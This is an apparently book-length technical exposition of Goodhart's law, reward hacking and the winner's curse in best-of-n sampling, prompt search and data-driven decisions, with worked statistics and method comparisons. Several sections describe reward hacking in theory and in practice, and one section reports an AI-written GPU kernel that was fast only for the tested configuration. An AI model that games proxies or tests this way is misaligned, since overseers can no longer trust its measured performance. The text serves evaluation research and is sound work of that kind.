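The last column shows an extreme case in which rare, large errors decide the winner. For less artificial errors, the effect of stronger selection depends on how quickly large values become rare. An error has a heavy tail if the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, as it does in a power law. The table assumes that true quality follows a normal distribution.

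| Error | Expected true quality as selection gets stronger |
|---|---|
| Normal, independent of quality | Keeps rising |
| Exponential, independent of quality | Levels off |
| Power law, independent of quality | Rises, then returns to the average |
| Largest for bad outputs | Can fall below the average |

A very high score requires high quality, a large error or some of both. If quality and error are both normally distributed, one very large value is much rarer than two moderately large ones, so a very high score usually reflects both. If errors follow a power law, a very high score is more likely to come from one enormous error, which carries no information about quality. Exponential errors fall between these cases. If quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, the average quality of very high scorers levels off at 1 above the mean.

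Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of the first and third rows. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the error, and consider only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold t. As t rises, the average of V returns to its value without selection if three conditions hold:

- X and V are independent.
- V has a finite mean.
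- X is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed, and the tail of V is sufficiently lighter than that of X.

As selection gets stronger, the average true quality V instead grows without limit if V is independent of the error X, V has a finite mean and no upper bound, and the tail of X falls faster than any exponential. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) likewise finds only a weak effect when errors are normally distributed. But if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than that of true quality, score and true quality become negatively correlated among the highest scores.

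Kwa and colleagues also examine reinforcement learning, where developers often add a penalty for KL divergence to keep a model close to its original behaviour. If the original model's proxy rewards have a heavy tail and a finite mean, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original model. This result holds even if the proxy's error is not independent of true quality.

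The proof works by making rare outputs with enormous rewards more likely. Suppose a reward exceeds x with probability 1/x³, so that one output in a billion has a reward above 1,000. Raising the frequency of those outputs to 1% adds more than 10 to the average reward and requires a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. Raising the frequency of rewards above a million to one in 100,000 adds as much and requires only about 0.0003 nats. If rewards were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, adding 10 to the average would require at least 50 nats.

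If true quality has a light tail, such a small divergence can barely change it. The policy then has a very high proxy reward but is no better than the original model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They prove that such policies exist, but not that training will find them.

The researchers tested two open reward models and found little sign of heavy tails. For the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, the rewards of 16,000 texts generated by a language model were approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Returning the best of these 1% of the time would have required 13 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. However, they could search only a tiny part of the possible sequences. A light-tailed reward also suggests a light-tailed error but does not prove it.

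### Errors that depend on quality

If reward models have light-tailed errors, the fall in Gao and colleagues' experiment needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and quality are not independent.

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the evaluator is unbiased at every level of quality and still fails. True quality is standard normal. The evaluator scores outputs with quality between −1 and 1 with a normal error that has a standard deviation of 2, and it scores all others exactly. An output that scores 4 is then almost certainly a mediocre one with a large error. Expected true quality is about 0.9 at a score of 2 but only 0.3 at a score of 4. At extreme scores it tends to 1, not to 0 as Kwa and colleagues say, because among the outputs scored with error, those with quality near 1 need the smallest error to reach a given score. With either limit, strong enough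 selection no longer finds excellent outputs.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, extend the normal model to errors that are correlated with quality. With quality variance s², error variance e² and covariance c, the average quality of candidates that score above a high threshold m is approximately

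m(s² + c)/(s² + e² + 2c),

where m is measured from the mean. If c is zero, the fraction is the shrinkage factor r. They assume that quality varies more than the error, which guarantees a positive fraction, so quality keeps rising. They call this benign Goodhart, because the correlation between score and quality still disappears among the top scorers.

Without that assumption, even normal errors can make selection harmful from the start. If quality has a standard deviation of 1, the error has a standard deviation of 2, and their correlation is −0.75, then the fraction is −0.25. Each extra point of score then means a quarter of a point less quality.

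Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest when quality is lowest. True quality then falls towards its minimum as selection gets stronger, and falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. Judging whether strong selection is safe therefore requires checking how good the highest-scoring outputs are, as well as measuring the tail of the evaluator's scores.

### Finding the turning point

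For best-of-n, one curve contains the necessary information. Let g(u) be the average true reward of outputs at percentile u of the proxy reward. The winner's percentile has density nuⁿ⁻¹, so the expected true reward is

R(n) = ∫ g(u)nuⁿ⁻¹ du,

with the integral running from 0 to 1.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) state that for any bounded true reward, R(n) either moves in one direction as n grows or has a single turning point. It can therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall (which they call reward hacking), or fall and then rise (which they call reward grokking).

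The theorem is too broad as stated. If g(u) = u − u¹⁰ + 0.2u¹⁰⁰, the true reward is bounded and never negative, but R(n) has two turning points. It rises to 0.53 at n = 3, falls to 0.18 near n = 170, and then climbs slowly towards 0.2.

The conclusion does hold if g has at most one turning point. Integrating by parts gives the slope of R:

R′(n) = ∫ g′(u)(−ln u)uⁿ du.

The factor −ln u is positive, and as n grows, uⁿ puts relatively more weight on high percentiles. If g rises to a single peak and then falls, this shifts weight from where g′ is positive to where it is negative, so once R starts to fall, it cannot rise again. The example with bad fooling outputs meets this condition because true quality rises with the score until the top 0.1%.

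Khalaf and colleagues' method, HedgeTune, estimates the turning point from a set of outputs with both proxy and true rewards. It converts the proxy rewards to percentiles, estimates the slope of R from the true rewards, and solves for the n where the slope is zero. The true rewards can come from an evaluator that is impractical for everyday use, because calibration happens only once.

HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-n, which picks an output at random, with probability growing exponentially with the output's proxy reward. The parameter λ sets how strongly it favours high rewards. At λ = 0 every output is equally likely, and at very large λ the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. The developer can keep a large n and lower λ to select less aggressively.

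Khalaf and colleagues first tested this on 60,000 responses to one summarization request. They set the true reward equal to the proxy except among the highest-scoring responses, where it fell as the proxy rose. When the two differed only in the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. The experiment was designed to have a single peak in true reward, so it mainly confirms that the calculation works.

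They then trained proxies with 44 million parameters on the preferences of a larger reward model, using 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels wrong. The test covered 800 requests with 12,600 responses each. Where true reward rose and then fell as selection grew stronger, a suitable n or λ reached the peak. For some proxies, any selection lowered true reward, so the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy.

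The calibration data must include the outputs that cause true quality to fall. In the example with one bad output in 1,000, a random calibration set of 1,000 outputs has a 37% chance of containing none. HedgeTune would then find no turning point, and the developer would conclude that a larger n is always better. Adding outputs from the top of the proxy ranking, weighted to reflect their true frequency, would reduce this risk. The developer should also plot R(n), because a zero slope may mark a low point rather than a peak.

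### Penalizing unfamiliar outputs

A different approach tries to identify outputs that the reward model scores unreliably. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) subtracts a penalty from the proxy reward of outputs unlike those the language model usually produces. This is a form of pessimism, the principle of trusting uncertain estimates less.

To measure unfamiliarity, they train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network predicts poorly on unusual text, so its squared error serves as the penalty. The system returns the output with the highest value of

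proxy reward − λ × prediction error,

where λ now sets the strength of the penalty. Training the network requires responses but no correct answers.

Yu and colleagues generated up to 512 responses per problem with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They trained the small network only on responses to GSM8K problems, so the other two benchmarks test whether the penalty works on unfamiliar tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512.

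| Benchmark | Reward only, best n | Reward only, n = 512 | Reward and penalty, best n | Reward and penalty, n = 512 | Penalty only, best n | Penalty only, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 82.6 | 81.1 | 81.3 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 13.6 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 11.0 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and raised the peak by 3.3 points. On the other two benchmarks, using the penalty alone, which means choosing the most typical response, did better than combining it with the reward model, so the reward model was making the choice worse.

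Some of the benefit of penalizing unfamiliar answers may come from catching formatting errors. In one case, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. That answer also broke the required format, which typical responses rarely do. The penalty can catch such failures, but it would also lower the score of a correct solution that took an unusual approach. It doesn't help when the reward model overrates a typical answer.

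How well the penalty works depends on what the small network has to predict. When Yu and colleagues had it predict the features of a randomly initialized network instead of the reward model's, accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the original method at its best penalty strength. Larger predictors that reproduced the features more accurately did slightly worse, probably because they also predicted the features of unusual responses well.

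### A 60% gain where none was possible

Repeatable error can remain even after a careful split of the data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, February 2026) demonstrates this with a simulation of refugee placement. Resettlement agencies assign refugees to cities, and researchers have proposed making the assignments with models that predict who will find work where. Nobody can observe how a refugee would have fared in another city, so evaluations usually rely on a model's predictions for the missing outcomes.

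Bastani and colleagues simulated refugees and 43 locations to resemble an earlier American study. A refugee's chance of employment depended equally on personal characteristics and location, but no kind of refugee benefited more than another from a particular place. Since every location was also full, all assignments produced the same expected employment. Model-based evaluation still showed gains of around 60%, within the 22 to 75% range that published studies had reported for real data.

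A simpler case from the same work shows why a second dataset may not help. Suppose a treatment's benefit rises steadily to 100 at 95% of the maximum dose, then drops to zero at the full dose. A straight line through the origin, fitted to unlimited, noise-free data from all doses, predicts a benefit of 97.5 at the full dose. An optimizer will therefore choose the full dose, where the real benefit is zero. Fitting a line to a second sample gives the same prediction, because the error comes from using a straight line. This is an example of extremal Goodhart in a model that is accurate at almost every dose.

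More flexible models can have the same problem. To keep predictions stable, they pull poorly supported estimates towards simpler patterns, so two models trained on separate samples can make the same mistake. Bastani and colleagues found 55 articles from ten years of *Management Science* that estimated a model, optimized a decision with it and reported the improvement. All but two used a model to evaluate the decision, and 35 used the same model to choose the decision and to evaluate it.

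An alternative is to use only refugees whom the agency happened to send where the new policy would have sent them, and to weight each one by the inverse of that placement's probability. If those probabilities are known and the policy comes from separate data, this estimate is unbiased. But with 43 locations, few placements match, so the estimate is noisy. The simulation does not show that real placement algorithms fail. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, the earlier researchers produced estimates without such a model and still found gains.

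### A fast program for the tested settings

Program search can produce a repeatable error even when every measurement is correct. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had language models speed up GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. One kernel for a cryptographic task ran 8.14 times as fast as the original in the search's tests, but only 0.90 times as fast in a held-out configuration. The model had written a fast path for polynomials of degree 2, the only degree in the search's tests, while the held-out configuration used degree 3.

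Each speed was the median of repeated timings, so chance variation does not explain the difference. More tests at degree 2 would have shown the same speed-up. Across two sets of tasks, 16 of 53 improvements did not carry over to the held-out configuration, though Gallego attributes two of these to hardware limits that left no room for a gain.

### Telling the two errors apart

Scoring the winner again on fresh items exposes random error, because the winner's luck does not carry over. But if the same evaluator assigns the new scores, its repeatable errors stay hidden. Finding them requires a check that does not share those errors, such as a review by human experts, a test of the final result, or a test in a configuration that the search never covered.

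The starting candidate needs the same checks, since an evaluator may overrate everything equally. In this invented example, a judge model guided a prompt search:

| Evaluation | Starting prompt | Winner | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model, selection set | 70 | 84 | 14 |
| Judge model, fresh items | 71 | 79 | 8 |
| Human experts, same fresh items | 69 | 72 | 3 |

The gain falls by 6 points on fresh items, which estimates the random error. It falls by another 5 points when experts replace the judge, which estimates the repeatable error. Both estimates are noisy when there are few items.

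In best-of-n sampling with a deterministic reward model, only the independent evaluator is informative. It should examine outputs the system selected. In the example with one bad output in 1,000, experts who read ten random outputs have a 1% chance of seeing a bad one. If they instead read the winners of ten separate samples of 1,000 outputs each, about six of the ten will be bad.

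## Estimating the winner's true performance

The simplest way to estimate the winner's true performance is to freeze it, so that no later result can change which candidate won, and then score it and the starting candidate on the same fresh items. The fresh items had no part in the choice, so however many candidates the winner beat, its luck on them averages zero, as it would for a prompt chosen in advance. This check does not remove repeatable errors, such as a judge model's bias towards long answers.

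The starting candidate has to be scored again, on the same fresh questions as the winner, because one set of questions can be easier than another. In the running example, the winner has a true accuracy of 75% and the starting prompt 71%. Suppose the fresh questions are easy, and the two prompts score 78% and 74%. The measured gain is 4 points, which matches the true gain. If the engineer instead subtracted the starting prompt's old score of 70%, the gain would appear to be 8 points.

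### How many fresh items a 2-point gain needs

If exactly one of the two prompts is right on a share d of items and the true gain is g, the standard error of the measured gain on m items is

√((d − g²)/m).

The next table applies this to a true gain of 2 points. The second column gives the number of items needed for a 95% margin of error of 2 points. With that many items, the 95% confidence interval still includes zero about half the time, so the third column gives the number needed for an 80% chance of showing that the gain is real.

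| Items on which the two prompts disagree | Items for a margin of 2 points | Items for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 280 | 580 |
| 5% | 480 | 970 |
| 10% | 960 | 2,000 |
| 20% | 1,900 | 3,900 |

An engineer can estimate d from the selection set before collecting new questions. If the winner fixed 17 of the 100 selection questions and broke 3, the two prompts disagree on about 20%, and detecting a 2-point gain would take about 3,900 questions. Detecting a 4-point gain would take about a quarter as many. Hu and Tang's 64-item audit, at 10% disagreement, has a standard error of 4 points.

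Scoring two prompts on 2,000 separate items takes 4,000 model runs, while a search that scores 1,000 prompts on 100 questions takes 100,000. The labelled items are the main expense, and an engineer who has no more of them must take some from the selection set.

Choosing with only part of the data makes the choice itself worse. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, measured the loss in simulations based on JOBSTART, a 13-site trial of job training for young Americans who had left high school. The task was to pick the site with the largest effect on earnings. When half the data was used to choose and the other half was kept for an unbiased estimate, the chosen site's true effect was on average $514, or more than 26%, lower than when all the data was used to choose.

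A prompt search can lose just as much. In the pool of 1,000 prompts whose true accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner chosen on 100 questions is truly 2.6 points better than the average prompt. Choosing on 50 questions reduces this to 1.9 points, a loss of 26%.

### Re-testing a few finalists

An engineer can also spend the extra items on several leading candidates, which improves the choice as well as the estimate. Schneider, Wistuba and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperband-based Bayesian Optimization for Black-box Prompt Selection*, build a whole search on this idea. Their method uses successive halving, which tests many prompts on a few items, drops the worse half, doubles the number of items and repeats. Nobody knows beforehand how many items the first cut needs, so Hyperband runs successive halving several times from different starting points. With 80 validation items,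 one schedule is:

| Run | Prompts tested at each stage |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8 on 10 items, 4 on 20, 2 on 40, 1 on 80 |
| 2 | 6 on 20 items, 3 on 40, 1 on 80 |
| 3 | 4 on 40 items, 2 on 80 |
| 4 | 4 on 80 items |

All prompts at a stage answer the same items, and each later stage keeps the earlier answers and adds new items. The schedule tests 22 prompts in 980 model runs, compared with 1,760 if every prompt answered all 80 items. Schneider and colleagues return the best-scoring prompt among those that answered all 80. Standard Hyperband would return the prompt with the best score at any stage, and that score could easily be a lucky 9 out of 10.

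They tested the method on ten tasks with three language models, choosing among 250 prompts per task. Their full method also uses a statistical model to predict which prompts are worth trying. Even when prompts were picked at random instead, Hyperband's validation error was 47% lower halfway through the budget and 11% lower at the end than that of a model-guided search that ran every prompt on all the items. The errors were rescaled so that the best prompt scores 0 and the worst 1.

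The advantage on new items was smaller. After a quarter of the budget, the full method's median improvement in test error over an earlier method based on successive halving was 4 to 7%. By the end, the improvement was about zero, although the full method's validation error was still slightly lower for all three models.

The best finalist's score is inflated again, for two reasons. First, choosing the highest score in the final comparison favors prompts that were lucky. If the eight prompts that reach 80 items were equally good, with a true accuracy of 70% and independent errors, the highest score would be 7.3 points too high on average. Scoring the prompts on the same items reduces this figure. Second, the 80 items include those used to make the earlier cuts, so a prompt that survived through luck keeps its lucky answers in its final score.

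Fresh items remove the second problem and shrink the first. Suppose the engineer with 1,000 prompts takes the five best and tests each on 1,000 new questions. The best of the five will score about 75.0% on average and have a true accuracy of about 74.0%. With 5% more model runs, the inflation falls from 13.6 points to 1.0, and the chosen prompt's true accuracy is 1.4 points higher. Including each finalist's original 100 answers in the average would add about another point of inflation, since the finalists scored about 12 points too high on them.

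### Shrinking the winner's score

Shrinkage needs no new test items. It replaces the winner's score with μ + r(score − μ), where μ is the pool's mean score and r is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between prompts. Both can be estimated from the pool's own scores. In the earlier pool of 1,000 prompts, each tested on its own 100 questions, the scores average 70% and have a variance of 25. Sampling error accounts for 21 of that and real differences for 4, so r is 0.16 and a top score of 86% shrinks to 72.6%.

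The estimate depends on the small difference between two large variances. With 1,000 prompts, chance alone could put r between 0.08 and 0.23, and the winner's estimate between 71.2% and 73.7%. With 20 prompts, r could be between 0 and about 0.5. Subtracting the expected maximum for the effective number of candidates also needs no new items, but the effective number is just as hard to estimate.

When all prompts answer the same questions, sampling error spreads their scores out less. If the prompts' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the error specific to each prompt has a variance of 4.2, not 21. An engineer who subtracted 21 from the variance of the observed scores would conclude that the prompts did not differ at all. The variance of the prompt-specific error has to be estimated by comparing the prompts question by question. Even then, the estimate of the winner's true performance still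 includes the error that all the prompts share.

The formula also assumes that true accuracies follow a normal distribution. Suppose instead that 990 of the prompts have a true accuracy of 70% and the other 10 have 85%, with the same error in every score. The formula would reduce a score of 86% to 71.7%. But a prompt with that score has an 81% chance of being one of the 10 better prompts, so its expected accuracy is 82.2%.

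Tweedie's formula avoids the assumption. According to Efron's *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011), Robbins first reported it in 1956. If each score x equals the true performance plus a normal error with variance e², then

expected true performance = x + e² × (slope of ln p at x),

where p(x) is the density of the scores in the pool. To see why, write p(x) as an average, over all true performances t, of the normal error curve centred on t. The slope of that curve at x is its height multiplied by (t − x)/e². Averaging over t and dividing by p(x) gives the expected value of t − x at that score, divided by e².

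The correction therefore depends on how quickly scores become rarer around the winner's score. If they become rarer quickly, many worse prompts could have reached that score by luck, and the estimate drops a long way. If the high scores form a separate cluster, the slope is gentler and the estimate drops less. For normally distributed scores, the slope at 86% is −16/25, and the formula gives 86 − 21 × 16/25 = 72.6%, the same as before.

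This method requires an estimate of the slope, though not a specified distribution of true performance. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes a version for genetic studies, which first sorts the estimated effects of all the DNA variants into bins of equal width. Genetic studies have many variants to fill the bins, but a prompt search may have only one score near the top, where it needs the slope. The method also assumes that errors are close to normal, which is a poor approximation for scores on 20 questions.

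Andrews and colleagues tested shrinkage that assumes a normal distribution on estimates of children's economic prospects in American neighbourhoods. The true distribution did not fit this assumption well. Shrinkage reduced the winner's curse but did not remove it. The intervals contained the true value in as few as 1% of simulations in some areas and in just over 80% in others.

### Confidence intervals for a winner

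An ordinary 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score. A winner's interval is centred too high. In the JOBSTART simulations that Andrews and colleagues considered most realistic, the estimate for the best site was too high almost 90% of the time, and its 95% interval contained the true effect less than 82% of the time.

The correction uses the fact that the winner had to beat the runner-up. Given that it won, its score comes from a normal curve with everything below the runner-up's score cut off. The corrected estimate is the true performance at which the observed score would be the median of that truncated curve. The ends of the 95% confidence interval are the true performances at which the observed score would fall at the curve's 2.5% and 97.5% points.

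For a prompt that scores 84% with a standard error of 4.6 points, in a pool with independent errors, the results are:

| Runner-up's score | Ordinary 95% interval | Corrected estimate | Corrected 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75 to 93% | 83.8% | 73 to 93% |
| 83% | 75 to 93% | 70% | 6 to 91% |

A clear winner needs almost no correction, but when the runner-up is close, the interval becomes nearly useless, because any prompt whose true accuracy is well below the cut-off would, if it won, be expected to score just above it. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) notes that these intervals are often very large when several candidates are competitive, and credits Kivaranovic and Leeb with showing that the intervals' expected length is infinite.

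A cruder method makes the ordinary interval wide enough to cover every candidate in the pool at once. For 1,000 independent prompts, that takes 4.05 standard errors on each side, or about 19 points. Andrews and colleagues recommend a hybrid that first builds such an all-candidate interval at the 99.5% level, then applies the truncated-curve method on the assumption that the winner's true score lies inside it. The hybrid interval is never longer than the 99.5% one, but its 95% coverage is guaranteed only on average over whichever candidate wins, and no longer for each possible winner. In simulations for *Valuing Winners*, the hybrid intervals were more stable but wider than they needed to be.

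The neighbourhood study shows what these guarantees cost. In the 50 largest commuting zones, Andrews and colleagues estimated how much higher children's adult incomes would rank if their families moved to the best-looking areas:

| Method | Average estimated gain | Average interval width |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.3 percentile points | 1.1 |
| Hybrid | 10.3 | 3.6 |
| Truncated curve | 8.2 | 21.5 |

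In the real JOBSTART data, one site in San Jose led by so much that the corrections moved its estimate by at most $3. A later attempt to copy its programme at 12 other sites produced no gain, and selection could not explain the failure.

All these intervals assume a fixed list of candidates whose scores were unbiased before anyone chose among them. A one-time choice from a pool of prompts can meet that condition, but a loop that writes new prompts from earlier winners meets it only if it scores its final shortlist on items the search never used.

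### SIREN

Zhang and colleagues, who distinguish a record of the best score from a forecast for the whole search procedure, published a method called SIREN in May 2026 and revised it in November. It starts when the search is over:

1. Freeze a shortlist of candidates.
2. Take evaluation items that the search never used and split them at random into two halves.
3. Score the shortlist on one half and give each candidate a weight proportional to exp(score/τ), where scores run from 0 to 1 and τ is a temperature.
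4. Score the candidates on the other half and take the weighted average.
5. Repeat with new splits, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.

A bootstrap then estimates the uncertainty by multiplying each item's contribution to the result by a random normal number, thousands of times, without running any model again. Each item's contribution includes its effect on both the average scores and the weights.

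SIREN uses soft weights so that the bootstrap works properly. If it took only the top scorer, a tiny change in the scores could switch the choice between two close candidates, and the bootstrap would miss that source of variation. In a simulation with two candidates, 95% intervals based on the top scorer contained their target only 89.8% of the time at the worst spacing between the candidates. With soft weights, the rate stayed between 93.7% and 96.0%.

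That simulation used a temperature of 0.1, but the main experiments on real prompts used 1. At that setting the weights are almost equal. Suppose one of ten prompts scores 84% and the other nine score 70%. The best gets a weight of 11.3% instead of 10%, so SIREN's estimate is 71.6%, compared with a plain average of 71.4%. If one prompt were perfect and the other nine never answered correctly, the perfect one would still get only 23% of the weight. SIREN with a temperature of 1 therefore estimates roughly how well a prompt drawn at random from the shortlist would do.

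Zhang and colleagues ran two search methods, random search and the MIPROv2 optimizer from the DSPy toolkit, on the mathematics and law questions in MMLU-Pro, with 11 open-weight models and four budgets. Each search used 100 training items and kept 6 or 10 prompts, and the evaluation used more than 1,100 separate items. The table gives the average distance, in percentage points, between each method's reported score and a common reference, the expected score of the soft-weighted shortlist.

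| Subject and search method | Highest score | Best prompt, one split | Best prompt, ten splits | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | +1.48 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.37 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.73 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.43 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

Zhang and colleagues label these distances "bias", but the winner's curse explains only part of the first column. With random search at the smallest budget, Qwen2.5-7B's best mathematics prompt scored 32.4%, while the reference was 21.3%. When the best prompt was chosen on one half of the items and scored on the other, the winners still averaged 32.3%, so nearly all of the 11-point gap is a real difference between the best prompt and a shortlist full of bad ones. An engineer would deploy the best prompt, and 32.4% is a good estimate of its performance,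 while SIREN's 21.3% is far too low.

The ten-split column gives a rough upper limit on the true inflation. Its method chooses the top scorer on one half of the items and scores that prompt on the other half. This avoids the winner's curse, but it picks slightly worse prompts because it chooses with less data. Averaged over all four rows, the highest score is 1.85 points above the reference and the ten-split score is 1.04 points above it. The inflation is therefore probably no more than about 0.8 points, and at least 1 point of the supposed bias is real merit.

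An appendix compares each method with a target that matches its own way of choosing. The highest score and SIREN do about equally well by this measure, with average absolute errors of 0.22 and 0.24 points. Both also correctly indicate whether the tuned system beats the default in 165 of 176 settings. The highest score was right in only 109 settings and SIREN in 167 when both were measured against the common reference.

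Zhang and colleagues calculated the figure of 0.22 points by treating the observed table of scores as the truth, drawing new samples of items from it, and valuing each chosen prompt by its average in the full table. Any luck in the original items therefore counts as real performance, so the figure does not measure the inflation on new questions either. The highest score in the table can never be below a target defined this way, so its average error and its average absolute error are the same.

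In a simulation with 500 items and identical candidates whose true performance was known, the highest score was 1.5 points too high with 3 candidates and 4.0 points too high with 50. SIREN's average error stayed within 0.3 points. When one team tried 50 candidates and a rival tried 3, the team that tried 50 reported the higher score 94% of the time, though neither had a better system.

Each of these reports takes the shortlist as fixed, so none accounts for how the results would vary if the search were rerun. Nested cross-validation accounts for this by setting aside one part of the data, running the whole search on the rest, testing the winner on the part set aside, and repeating this for every part. Zhang and colleagues did this for one model on the law questions, with 20 complete searches. The winners averaged 32.4% on the items set aside, close to the 32.7% average of SIREN's reports.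 In a separate experiment with ten searches, however, the difference between one search's soft-weighted shortlist and the average winner had a 95% interval from −3.0 to +1.9 points, which is too wide to show that SIREN can replace rerunning the search.

### How a held-out set wears out

A held-out set gives unbiased scores only while nobody uses those scores to make choices. If an engineer runs 20 searches, tests each winner on the same 500 held-out items and deploys the best, the held-out set has become a selection set. If all 20 winners had a true accuracy of 72% and their errors were independent, the best one's reported score would be about 3.7 points too high on average.

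Combining candidates can make the set unreliable much faster than picking the best one. Suppose 101 programs answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions by guessing at random. The best will score about 54%. Suppose someone who has seen only the 101 scores, not the questions or the answer key, reverses the answers of every program that scored below 50% and lets all 101 vote. Each program is then right slightly more than half the time on those questions, and the vote combines these small advantages to score about 60%. On new questions, the vote would still be right only about half the time.

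In 2015, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed a remedy, the reusable holdout, in *Science*. The engineer can use the held-out set only through a program, which compares each candidate's score on the selection set with its score on the held-out set. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, to which the program adds random noise, it returns the selection score, so the engineer learns only that the two roughly agree. If they differ by more, the program returns the held-out score with some noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the engineer needs new data.

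With a threshold of 4 points, a prompt that scores 76% on the selection set and 74.5% on the held-out set would usually get back 76%. A prompt that scores 84% on the selection set and 75% on the held-out set would get back 75% plus noise and use up a unit. The random programs would mostly get back their selection scores, so the vote built from them would fit the selection set and visibly fail on the held-out set.

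The method suits large datasets better than typical prompt searches. A threshold of 4 points is too coarse for judging a 2-point gain, and a smaller threshold works only if the errors in both scores are much smaller than the threshold. When the selection set has 100 questions, most leading candidates will have selection and held-out scores that differ by more than 4 points, and each of these candidates will use up a unit of budget. The ladder mechanism that Bertran and colleagues used limits the same leak by revealing only whether a candidate beats the best so far.

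### Choosing a method

Repeatable errors remain under every method in the table, so the last column lists only the other ones.

| Method | Data cost | Main assumption | What it estimates | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh items for the winner and the starting candidate | Hundreds to thousands of labelled items | Items match the intended tasks | True gain of this winner | Sampling error |
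| Fresh items for a few finalists | Fresh items, run on each finalist | New scores exclude the old items | True performance of the best finalist | Small inflation from the last choice |
| Shrinkage towards the pool average | None | Normal true performance and errors | Winner's expected true performance | Luck shared by all candidates, error in r |
| Tweedie's formula | None, but many candidates | Normal errors of known size | Winner's expected true performance | Shared luck, uncertain slope near the top |
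| Truncated-curve and hybrid intervals | None | Fixed pool, nearly normal errors | Range for the winner's true performance | Great width when the race is close |
| Repeated splits, taking the top scorer | Items the search never used | Frozen shortlist | Performance of a winner chosen on half the items | Slight pessimism, narrow intervals near ties |
| SIREN at a temperature of 1 | Items the search never used | Frozen shortlist | Nearly the shortlist's average | Gap between that average and the winner |
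| Nested cross-validation | Many complete searches | Searches on less data are representative | Average result of the search procedure | Sampling error, little about one winner |
| Reusable holdout | A large held-out set | Selection scores are mostly accurate | Performance of many candidates, to within a threshold | Differences smaller than the threshold |
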